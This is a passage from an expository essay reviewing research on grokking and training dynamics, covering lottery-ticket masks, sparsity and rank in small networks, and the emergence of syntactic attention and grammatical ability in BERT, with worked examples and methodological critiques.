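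Specifying one of the 9,880 possible hidden sets takes only about 13 bits. A mask over the 40,000 connections between 40 inputs and 1,000 neurons could hold almost 39,000 bits, even if it always keeps 40% of the connections.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* acknowledges that finding winning tickets relies heavily on training data, and suggests that their structure is fitted to the task. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) shows this directly. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, as does one with a random mask. The untrained network does better than chance with a mask based on the largest weights of a trained network.

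*One ticket to win them all* (2019) shuffled masks within each layer, which destroys the pattern of connections but preserves the share of weights each layer keeps. These shares alone were very informative. Because a shuffled mask still contains this useful information, a fully random mask is the fairest comparison.

Unlike the masks from random deletion and the three other methods, Minegishi and colleagues' masks had visible periodic patterns, which matched the waves that networks use for modular addition. The grokked ticket's weights were already periodic at epoch 2,000, when the dense network's were still unstructured. The ticket's faster learning therefore shows that the structure helps, but not that networks in ordinary training generalise because they find this structure first.

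A retrained ticket may not use the same internal solution as the network that supplied its mask. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) therefore measures a ticket's accuracy separately from how well it recovers particular internal codes.

### Pruning a network that has only memorised

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues learned a mask instead of taking one from a network that had already generalised. They froze the weights of a network that had memorised its training sums and gave each connection a score. This method, called edge-popup, trains the scores on the training data and uses only the connections with the highest scores.

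Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs without any change to the weights. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% by epoch 1,400. Combining the two was fastest at first, with 82% at epoch 600, compared with 53% for weight decay alone.

The memorising network therefore contained a subnetwork that generalised much better than the whole. This is better evidence for the sparsity-first account than the retrained tickets, because removing connections was enough to improve generalisation. But choosing among thousands of connections by gradient descent is also a form of learning, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training works by selecting connections. It shows only that selecting them can replace changing their weights.

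Minegishi and colleagues also deleted 81% of a network's weights and retrained the remaining ticket without weight decay. It generalised fully, so weight decay was unnecessary once the network had the right connections. Weight decay may still have been necessary for finding those connections, since they came from a network trained with it.

### Sparsity without a finished solution

Sparsity can help from the start when it matches the task. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* studies networks that learn the parity of $k$ out of $n$ inputs, where each neuron starts with non-zero weights on only $s$ inputs. For $s$ somewhat larger than $k$, its theorem gives a required width proportional to $(n/s)^k$ and a number of training examples proportional to $n^2(s/k)^{k-1}$. With $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, reducing $s$ from 40 to 10 cuts the number of examples by a factor of 16 but raises the width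 by a factor of 64, ignoring constants.

Each extra neuron is another chance to start with the right inputs. If each neuron starts with 10 random inputs, about 12 in 1,000 will include all three hidden positions. Those neurons start with only seven irrelevant inputs instead of 37. In the experiments, sparse starting weights and greater width also reduced the amount of data needed. This may be why a random mask worked well in Leon's parity networks but not in the addition networks of Minegishi and colleagues.

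However, having few inputs per neuron is different from having few active neurons. Sparse connections help here because the network has many neurons in which to try them, and deleting most of those neurons at the start would remove that advantage.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* gives the clearest case in which pressure towards sparsity produces generalisation. The task is to recover a list of coefficients, most of them zero, from too few measurements. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0) and the only measurement is $3a_1 + a_2 = 3$. Among the exact fits, (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, while (0.9, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares.

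With a small penalty on absolute values, gradient descent first fits the measurements and later recovers the true coefficients. According to the theorem, the delay between the two is on the order of $1/(\alpha\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Squared weight decay also causes an abrupt change in error, but it does not lead to the true coefficients. The result supports the sparsity-first account for this task, although here finding the sparse solution is the same event as finding the correct answer.

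In larger networks, other interventions can match the effect of sparsity. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. On modular addition, the mixture of experts reached 99% test accuracy after about 8,700 epochs, compared with 24,000 for the ordinary network. In a larger comparison, all 20 mixtures grokked within 40,000 epochs, but only 12 of 20 ordinary networks did. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, was faster still. The speed-up therefore did not require a lasting sparse structure, since dropout does not confine computation to a fixed small subnetwork. The paper treats the effect as a by-product of how sparse training changes optimisation.

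### Falling rank in modular addition

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, ask the same causal question about rank, the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. They measure effective rank by converting the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its directions, into shares $p_i$ that add up to one:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

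Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 from 30 different sets of starting weights, and 29 runs grokked. Those 29 runs all memorised their training data within 250 steps, but reached 95% test accuracy, which the paper calls the grokking onset, only between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix feeding the 512 ReLU neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after this onset, whether the onset came early or late.

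By step 4,000, weight decay had removed most of the random starting weights. After that step, effective rank fell by 15–23% in seven networks that memorised but never grokked. It fell by 60% in the networks that grokked.

Onset is defined as 95% test accuracy, by which point a network has almost finished generalising, so a fall in rank before onset doesn't show that rank fell before generalisation began. Rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before onset, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and in 28 of the 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10%. The fall in rank therefore didn't start the rise in accuracy, but most of the rise happened while rank was falling.

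### Low rank from the start

Because timing cannot establish cause, Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of individual matrices throughout training. They wrote a matrix as a product $AB$, whose rank cannot exceed the number of columns in $A$. Splitting a matrix this way changes training even without a rank limit, so they compared the rank-limited networks with a control that had a split matrix but no limit. The table gives the results for the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a list of values.

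| Limit on the embedding's rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset in those runs | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (split matrix) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 32% |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83% |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 12% |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 14% |

Of the 20 capped runs, 15 failed to grok. The finished solution needs only about eight directions of the embedding, so limits of 16, 24 and 32 left room for it, yet 10 of the 15 runs at those limits failed. Training may require more directions than the finished solution uses. But runs with a limit of 24 did much better than runs with a limit of 32, which suggests that five runs per setting are too few to show how the harm depends on rank.

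Limiting the rank of the matrix feeding the ReLU neurons to 32 left the average onset of grokking almost unchanged, and tighter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their interventions support the slightly narrower conclusion that imposing low rank from the start does not speed up grokking.

The split control was essential in the second network, which has a single hidden layer. Splitting its first matrix without limiting the rank moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. With a rank limit of 32, the onset came at about step 4,100. A comparison with only the original network would have suggested that low rank speeds up grokking threefold, but it actually slowed the split network down.

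This second network also gives evidence against a common cause. Trained with a squared-error loss, it grokked at around step 12,700 without weight decay and slightly later with a weight decay of 0.1. Its effective rank fell by 15% without weight decay but by only 0.5% with it. Weight decay therefore did not cause both grokking and the fall in rank, and it made the fall smaller.

A penalty on the nuclear norm, which favours low rank, delayed grokking in this network from step 12,700 to step 16,200. But in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, the same kind of penalty induced grokking, and a stronger penalty induced it sooner. The results may differ because the network of Mehendale and Chopra generalises without any penalty, so an extra constraint only slows generalisation.

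### Few directions and few neurons

A weight matrix can have low rank while every neuron stays active. If 1,000 neurons all have incoming weights proportional to the same list, the matrix has rank 1 and no inactive neurons. But if only eight neurons have non-zero incoming weights, the rank cannot exceed eight. In the eight-neuron parity circuit, the rank is 3 because all eight neurons use the same three inputs.

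A rank limit of 3 on a parity network would still allow all 1,000 neurons to remain active. It would test whether the network benefits from reading few directions, not from having few neurons. The rank experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about the subnetworks of Merrill and colleagues.

In the squared-error network, the number of directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 soon after the onset, but preserving the outputs to within 10% still took about 122 of 128 directions. The predictions had become harder to change because the gap between the correct answer and the other answers had grown, while the outputs depended on as many directions as before. Effective sparsity is also based on whether predictions stay the same, so growing outputs could explain part of its sudden fall in the parity network, but not all of it, because the norms of most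 neurons also shrank.

### Generalisation without sparsification

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick found that their network became sparser as it grokked, losing the largest share of its weights in the later layers. They trained it to sort 8-by-8 grids of up and down spins into four energy classes. The network had four hidden layers of 48 neurons, and they multiplied the usual starting weights by seven to make grokking more likely. Test accuracy rose from about 55% during overfitting to about 83%.

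Hutchison and Yevick argue that the network cannot classify new grids reliably unless it is sparse enough, but their own dropout experiment suggests that it can generalise without first collapsing to a small subnetwork. In a network with 144 neurons per layer, switching off even a random 4% of them at each step sped up generalisation. With more than about 5% switched off, training and test accuracy rose together, while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. However, Hutchison and Yevick estimated this number by analysing the weights, much as they had for the original network, rather than by deleting neurons and checking the predictions, so they could have missed a smaller active subnetwork.

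*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of neurons that output zero falls quickly during memorisation and then rises again. With stronger weight decay, the rise starts sooner and the delay before grokking is shorter. This pattern is consistent with weight decay causing sparsity and generalisation separately, but it fits the sparsity-first account equally well, because weight decay could speed up generalisation by making the network sparse.

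### Attention on the right tokens

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) applies the lottery-ticket idea to attention. Its transformer has one layer with a single attention head and adds two numbers modulo 113. Each input has five tokens: a start marker, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign. Only the two numbers determine the answer, so the ideal head gives each of them half of its attention.

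They argue that if a head puts little attention on an informative token, its output barely changes when that token changes. If the rest of the network can't amplify small differences much, it can't produce a different answer. Once the network has memorised its training data, the loss provides almost no signal to correct this until weight decay weakens the memorised solution.

To avoid the wait, Hidajat and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the ideal attention. The penalty's gradient with respect to each token's score is the current attention minus the ideal attention. If attention is spread evenly, at 0.2 per token, the gradient is −0.3 for each of the two numbers and +0.2 for each other token, so a descent step raises the numbers' scores. They call this penalty, applied to a network with new random weights, a Bayesian ticket. With it, the network generalised at least as early as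 a pruned lottery ticket did. The time to grok fell roughly in inverse proportion to the penalty's strength, up to a limit.

The controls distinguish the effect of sparse attention from that of correct attention. General penalties that favour concentrated attention sped up grokking, but the penalty that specified the right tokens sped it up more. When Hidajat and colleagues forced attention onto the uninformative tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance even when they controlled the weight norm. This is unsurprising, because the network could no longer use the numbers it had to add. With ideal attention but no control over the norm, the network generalised only partly.

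The experimenter supplies the ideal attention, so the Bayesian ticket contains part of the answer, just as a grokked ticket does. On sparse parity, with three hidden positions among 20, the transition was noisier or faster than on addition. The proof that correct attention combined with a suitable norm is sufficient also assumes that the rest of the network will learn the right solution once attention is in place. Even with perfectly concentrated attention, a network can still use all of its neurons.

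### What each experiment excludes

The exclusions hold only for the networks and kinds of sparsity that each experiment tested.

| Experiment | Relation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random and other early masks, by Minegishi and colleagues | Deleting enough connections speeds up generalisation, whichever ones remain |
| Ticket without weight decay, by Minegishi and colleagues | Generalisation always needs weight decay, even with the right connections in place |
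| Limits on rank, by Mehendale and Chopra | Low rank from the start is enough to speed up grokking |
| Squared-error network without weight decay, by Mehendale and Chopra | Weight decay causes both generalisation and falling rank |
| Recovery of sparse coefficients, in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* | Sparsity is always just a by-product of generalisation |
| Dropout, in *Grokking in the Ising Model* | A network must lose most of its active neurons before it can generalise |
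| Attention on uninformative tokens, by Hidajat and colleagues | Concentrated attention is enough, wherever it falls |

All three accounts remain possible for the parity network of Merrill and colleagues. An experiment could help distinguish between them by preventing the other 992 or 994 neurons from shrinking below a set norm, while leaving them free to change direction. If the network still generalised at the usual time, that would rule out both the sparsity-first account and a common cause that works by shrinking those neurons. If it didn't, that would count against the generalisation-first account, unless the neurons held at that norm were still adding enough memorised noise to hide a rule that the network had already learned.

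## Attention to grammatical neighbours before grammatical ability in BERT

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2024) had no known formula to work from, as there is for parity and modular addition, so they compared BERT's attention with grammatical parses, and its predictions with judgements about which sentences are grammatical. They followed both through training to see which changed first.

Chen and colleagues trained the standard-sized BERT three times, from different random initial weights, on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books. Each step used 256 texts of 512 tokens, so the models had processed about 2.6 billion tokens by step 20,000. (The paper's figure, about 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, seems to be a thousand times too low.) They planned for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, during which all three runs stayed numerically stable.

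### From attention weights to a score

The probe uses the attention weights of a single head to predict each word's grammatical parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "nests" is "builds". The table shows invented attention weights for one head.

| Other word | Attention from "nests" to it | Attention from it to "nests" | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
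| bird | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| builds | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ugly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The probe keeps the larger weight for each pair and picks the word with the highest value, here "builds", which is correct. If it used only the attention from "nests", it would wrongly pick "ugly". In symbols, if $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, the head's guess for word $i$ is

$$\arg\max_{j}\ \max(\alpha_{ij},\ \alpha_{ji})$$

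The probe then chooses a head for each grammatical relation. For direct objects, it checks all 144 heads on every direct object in the test text and keeps the head with the most correct guesses. It does the same for subjects, determiners and so on. It takes the guess for each word from the head chosen for that word's relation, and the UAS is the share of these guesses that are correct. Four of the five words in the example have a parent, so three correct guesses would give a UAS of 75%.

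This score differs from the 34.5% that Clark and colleagues found for the best single head, because the probe can use a different head for each relation. It also differs from their 77%, which came from a classifier they trained to read parses from attention. UAS values are comparable only if they come from the same kind of probe.

Chen and colleagues computed UAS on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal. The probe needs the reference parse to know which relation each word has, so it could not parse new text. By their formulas, it also chooses and scores the heads on the same sentences, which favours heads that are right by chance. If a relation occurred only five times and each head independently had a one-in-five chance of being right each time, at least one of the 144 heads would almost certainly be right three or more times. But rare relations contribute little to the overall score,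 so this effect cannot explain a large rise.

A larger problem is that heads can also score well on UAS by following word order. A head that always attended to the next word would link about half of all determiners to the right noun. A rise in UAS may therefore come partly from heads that have learned word positions.

### Scoring grammar with sentence pairs

BLiMP tests grammatical ability through the model's predictions. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence. Chen and colleagues give the example "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

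BERT doesn't directly give the probability of a whole sentence. The scoring procedure therefore hides each token in turn, takes the probability that BERT gives to the hidden token, and adds up the logarithms:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

This sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The last word affects it most in the example, but the other words contribute too, since "patients" is also easier to predict when "themselves" is visible. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the grammatical sentence averages −0.8 and the ungrammatical one −6.0. If these are averages per token, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 45% and 0.25%. BERT is marked correct on a pair if the grammatical sentence scores higher by any margin.

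When the sentences in a pair have different numbers of tokens, the result can depend on whether the score is a sum or an average. A sentence with a total of −10 over five tokens scores higher than one with −11 over six by sum, but lower by average. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using only pairs of sentences with equal length.

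### Locating a break

Chen and colleagues use a formula to date the sudden changes. For a measure $f$ and a distance $\Delta$ in training steps, the break is the step $t$ with the largest value of

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the gain after $t$ minus the gain before it. Suppose UAS is 20% at step 15,000, 22% at step 20,000, 45% at step 25,000 and 48% at step 30,000, and $\Delta$ is 5,000. The value is 23 − 2 = 21 points at step 20,000 and 3 − 23 = −20 points at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000, where the rise begins. For a measure that falls, such as the loss, the sign must be reversed, because the formula would otherwise give the end of the fall.

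The formula returns a training step for any curve, even a smooth one, so the size of the change is needed to tell whether the break is real. The formula also amplifies noise. If each measurement has an independent random error of one point, the formula's value has an error of about 2.4 points. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, instead used the first checkpoint at which a measure passes a fixed threshold. This makes the result less sensitive to small fluctuations but dependent on the choice of threshold.

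### Two onsets within one drop in loss

In all three of Chen and colleagues' runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and UAS spiked during the first part of this fall. They call the start of the spike the structure onset. UAS then levelled off, more steadily in some runs than in others, while the loss kept falling. During the second part of the fall, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, a point they call the capabilities onset.

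The model's grammar was still far from perfect afterwards. Its average BLiMP accuracy was 74% at step 100,000 and 75% at step 300,000, compared with 50% for guessing. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports 81% for GPT-BERT, a more recent model trained on only 10 million words.

The averages also hide differences between tests. Accuracy clearly improved at the capabilities onset on most kinds of BLiMP pair, but on some kinds it had fallen at the structure onset. Chen and colleagues also briefly trained copies of each checkpoint on each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Scores on most of these tasks rose suddenly at the structure onset, before the model improved on BLiMP.

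At the structure onset, BERT also abruptly improved at filling in a word from a short stretch of surrounding text, whatever the length of the stretch. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints too far apart to show whether these gains were simultaneous. The same limit affects the two main onsets, which fall within a span of about 10,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues take the order to mean that grammatical ability depends on grammatical attention. They compare it to a chess test in which language models get steadily better at suggesting legal moves as they get larger, but only large ones can find checkmate in one move. However, attention to neighbouring words might form first because it is easier to learn than the agreement rules in BLiMP, not because it is a prerequisite, and both might depend on something else. To test for a dependency, Chen and colleagues also suppressed and encouraged this attention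 during training.

### Complexity between the onsets

Chen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of BERT's internal representations, mainly by measuring their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. Points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each needs three coordinates.

The method, called TwoNN, finds each point's two nearest neighbours and divides the distance to the farther one by the distance to the nearer one. If the points are spread evenly over a small region with $d$ dimensions, the ratio exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. Half of the ratios are then above $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension, about 1.41 in two and about 1.07 in ten. The method estimates $d$ from the observed ratios. Here each point was the list of numbers that BERT computes for the marker at the start of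 a text.

Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, with a steep drop just before the structure onset. It rose between the two onsets and then fell again. Chen and colleagues use the squared length of the loss gradient to estimate how much information the weights hold. This measure also rose sharply while the attention structure formed, and it began to fall at the capabilities onset.

Chen and colleagues call the period between the onsets a memorisation phase, followed by compression. The term has a different meaning here than in work on grokking, since BERT's loss was falling on mostly fresh text. The measurements show that the representations became more varied, but they don't show that the model was storing examples.

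The norm of the classifier weights rose throughout training and began to rise faster at the capabilities onset. Unlike the norms of the future subnetwork in the parity networks, it did not signal the onset beforehand, and it is calculated over a large group of weights rather than a few selected neurons.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

A score can jump suddenly because of how researchers calculate it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection in 2023 to claims that large language models acquire abilities abruptly as they grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found that many of the jumps became mostly smooth curves under continuous measures, though they accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

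Exact-match accuracy can rise sharply even when per-token accuracy improves steadily. If a model gets each of an answer's ten tokens right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

UAS and BLiMP accuracy also count each item as either right or wrong. An attention head is right about a word only when it gives the word's syntactic parent the most attention, and the model is right about a sentence pair only when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If thousands of pairs crossed that threshold at the same time, a small shift in the probabilities could produce a large jump in accuracy. If they crossed at different times, accuracy would rise more smoothly, so thresholds are less likely to create a jump here than in an exact-match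 score.

The breaks remained when Chen and colleagues replaced both measures with continuous ones. They replaced UAS with the average attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. As they describe it, these probabilities come from the marker at the start of the text rather than from hiding each word, so the second replacement also changed how sentences were scored.

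The share can also exaggerate a jump, even though it has no threshold. It depends on the difference between the logarithms of $p$ and $\bar p$. If that difference rises evenly from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the share goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so most of the change comes in the middle. Plotting the difference itself would be a stricter test. The best evidence against the objection is probably the loss, which is continuous and also falls steeply, although it does not show that grammar in particular improved suddenly.

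Plotting the measures against training steps could also create an artificial jump. If the weights moved five times as far per step for a while, gradual learning would look five times as steep. The learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and then declined steadily, so it did not change abruptly near the onsets. The breaks also appeared when Chen and colleagues plotted their measures against the weight norm, the weights' distance from their starting values, or the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled. They accept, however, that the breaks might disappear with other optimiser settings or a different architecture.

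Later work suggests that the objection applies to some sudden gains but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice tests by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, a sum of squared errors in the probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

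*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models trained from different starting weights. The models' results still formed separate clusters under a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions a criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used in part of their analysis, which counts a jump only if the range of scores is more than 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

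### No correlation across 25 finished models

Chen and colleagues compared the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds. They found no significant correlation between a finished model's UAS and either its loss or its BLiMP accuracy, although one might expect models with more grammatical attention to perform better if such attention supports grammatical ability.

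They report $R^2$ values of −2821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP, which are very odd numbers for a correlation. The usual definition compares a set of predictions $\hat y_i$ with always guessing the average $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average gives 0. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average. An ordinary straight line with an intercept, fitted and scored on the same data, can't give a negative value, because a flat line at the average would already give 0.

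An $R^2$ of −317 means the typical error is about 18 times the spread of the BLiMP scores, and −2821 means about 53 times the spread of the losses. Values like these could arise if someone used UAS, without rescaling it, as the prediction of the other quantity. Chen and colleagues do not explain their calculation, so the two numbers are weak evidence of how closely the measures are related, and their scatter plots are better evidence.

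A weak relationship could still exist. With 25 models, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or larger to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.3. All 25 models had finished training, and probably all had grammatical heads, so comparing them can show whether somewhat more of this structure goes with better grammar, but not what would happen without it.

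Grammatical attention still fails a test that Naomi Saphra, one of the paper's authors, recommends. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that a structure and a behaviour are probably linked if they are correlated across many random starts when everything else is controlled for. She also says that a structure and the function it supports should arise together. Grammatical attention meets this condition in the masked language model, which she gives as an example.

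One explanation is that the heads matter while the model is learning but become less important later. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, suggest this as a possible reading of their experiment on GPT-2, an older model that predicts the next word. They took four heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to another noun. For example, after "The woman by the window is", the heads could attend only to "window".

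The next-word predictions were scored from 0, as if the window were the subject, to 1, as if the woman were. Changing the heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the right noun as the subject. Changing four random heads instead had a clearly smaller effect on one of the two measures, but not on the other. Other parts of GPT-2 might also carry information about the subject, and there are no public checkpoints to show whether the heads mattered more earlier in its training.

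### Other masked models

Five of the MultiBERTs have public checkpoints from during training, but these are too far apart to show whether UAS or BLiMP accuracy rose first. UAS had spiked and levelled off within 20,000 steps, and BLiMP accuracy seems to have risen in the same period. These changes came somewhat earlier than in the models that Chen and colleagues trained with largely the same settings, so the timing varies between runs.

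Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied the same structure in a smaller BERT with four layers of eight heads. They varied the amount of data instead of following one long run. Each model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, always with the same words hidden. They measured UAS at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate text. Their UAS uses one head for all relations, so its values are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

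UAS rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small sets overfitted early and did not develop the structure, while those trained on large sets developed it abruptly during training. The four most frequent relations appeared at about the same dataset size. The structure emerged at all four learning rates tested, though the learning rate somewhat affected the dataset size at which it appeared.

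To explain this, Catteau and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model that has to find the one informative token in a sequence. Part of the signal is the same in every sequence, and part changes sign at random. Two identical heads can use only the constant part. To use the other part, one head has to detect its positive version and the other its negative. The best solution to the training problem switches from identical to specialised heads at a critical ratio of training sequences to token dimensions. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully proven for this case, but simulations agreed with the result.

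The sudden appearance of specialised heads may therefore depend on how much data the model has seen as well as on how gradient descent changes the weights. In the simplified model with weak regularisation, the heads can also become different by fitting random noise, without learning the changing part of the signal, so different attention patterns alone are not evidence of better generalisation.

Catteau and colleagues did not measure BLiMP accuracy, so their experiment cannot show whether grammatical attention comes before grammatical ability. For masked models, the evidence for that order still comes mainly from the three runs of Chen and colleagues, all on English text.

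## Suppressing and encouraging grammatical attention during training

Chen and colleagues tested whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on grammatical attention by training more models and changing how strongly each could attend to grammatically related words. The order in which grammatical attention and BLiMP accuracy rose in BERT was not enough to settle the question.

### The penalty

They first ran an automatic parser over the Wikipedia part of the training text to find the grammatical links between words. They then added a term to the loss:

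$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, so the double sum counts every link in the text once. The score $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model attends along a link:

$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h}\ \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h}\ \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

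Each maximum is taken over all 144 heads. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "builds" in any head is 0.8, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.6, then $\gamma$ is 1.4.

Training reduces the total loss, so a positive $\lambda$ suppresses grammatical attention and a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 to suppress it temporarily. A text of 512 tokens has at most about 500 links, each with a score of at most 2, so the penalty adds at most about 1 to the loss. This is substantial compared with the ordinary loss, which is about 2 later in training.

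Because $\gamma$ depends only on the strongest head, the penalty mostly discourages specialised heads. The penalty for one head with a weight of 0.8 on a related word is eight times the penalty for eight heads with weights of 0.1 each, although the total attention is the same. This suits a study of specialisation, but the model can still pass information between related words in other ways.

### What removing heads afterwards can't show

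Removing a head from a finished model tests whether that model still works without it. The result can overstate the head's importance, because the rest of the network has adapted to its presence. Chen and colleagues describe a structure that forms early and then becomes vestigial, like the human tailbone. Removing it can still do damage if other parts of the network have learned to cancel its output.

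Removing a head after training can also understate its importance, if the head mattered during learning but became redundant later. The heads responsible for a behaviour can change during training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a model that predicts the next word. Two heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head controlled it later, while the model's accuracy stayed high. An experiment on the finished model would have identified only the later head.

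Changing the training process tests whether the model would have learned the ability without the structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about induction heads, which copy the continuation of an earlier passage when the passage starts to repeat. Removing such a head at the end of training shows that the model needs it then, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop. However, intervening during training can affect everything the model learns afterwards, including things unrelated to grammar.

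### Four versions of BERT

Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT with three altered versions. They promoted grammatical attention throughout training in one, suppressed it throughout in another, and suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps in the third. The table gives averages over three runs of each version, after 100,000 steps (about 13 billion tokens) and 300,000 steps. The GLUE figure is the average score across the benchmark's language-understanding tasks, after three passes of extra training on each task.

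| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training left both curves without the clear breaks that mark the structure and capabilities onsets. BLiMP accuracy was 7 points below the baseline at step 100,000 and 13 points below at step 300,000.

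The penalty seems to have harmed grammar more than it harmed word prediction in general. The suppressed model also had a higher loss, so it might have learned everything more slowly, but its grammar was still worse than the baseline's when their losses were similar. At step 300,000 the suppressed model had a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the baseline's 1.77 at step 100,000. Their GLUE scores were also close, at 0.73 and 0.74, but their BLiMP accuracies were 62% and 74%. The promoted model had a higher loss than the suppressed model, but its BLiMP accuracy was also higher.

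Each version had only three runs. Chen and colleagues report that the 7-point difference is statistically significant. The 13-point difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, which, with so few runs, is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

Promoting grammatical attention lowered the loss early in training but made the model much worse at predicting words later. It made no difference to BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000, and the 2-point advantage at step 300,000 is well within the margin of error.

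Suppression for the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, but only by 0.02. Chen and colleagues chose this release time from several they tried because its loss was lowest at that step, so part of its lead may be luck. The lead was gone by step 300,000, so suppression at most made the model learn faster. The two versions still made somewhat different predictions, and their output probabilities differed more on average than those of two ordinary models with different starting weights.

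### The strategy that forms under suppression

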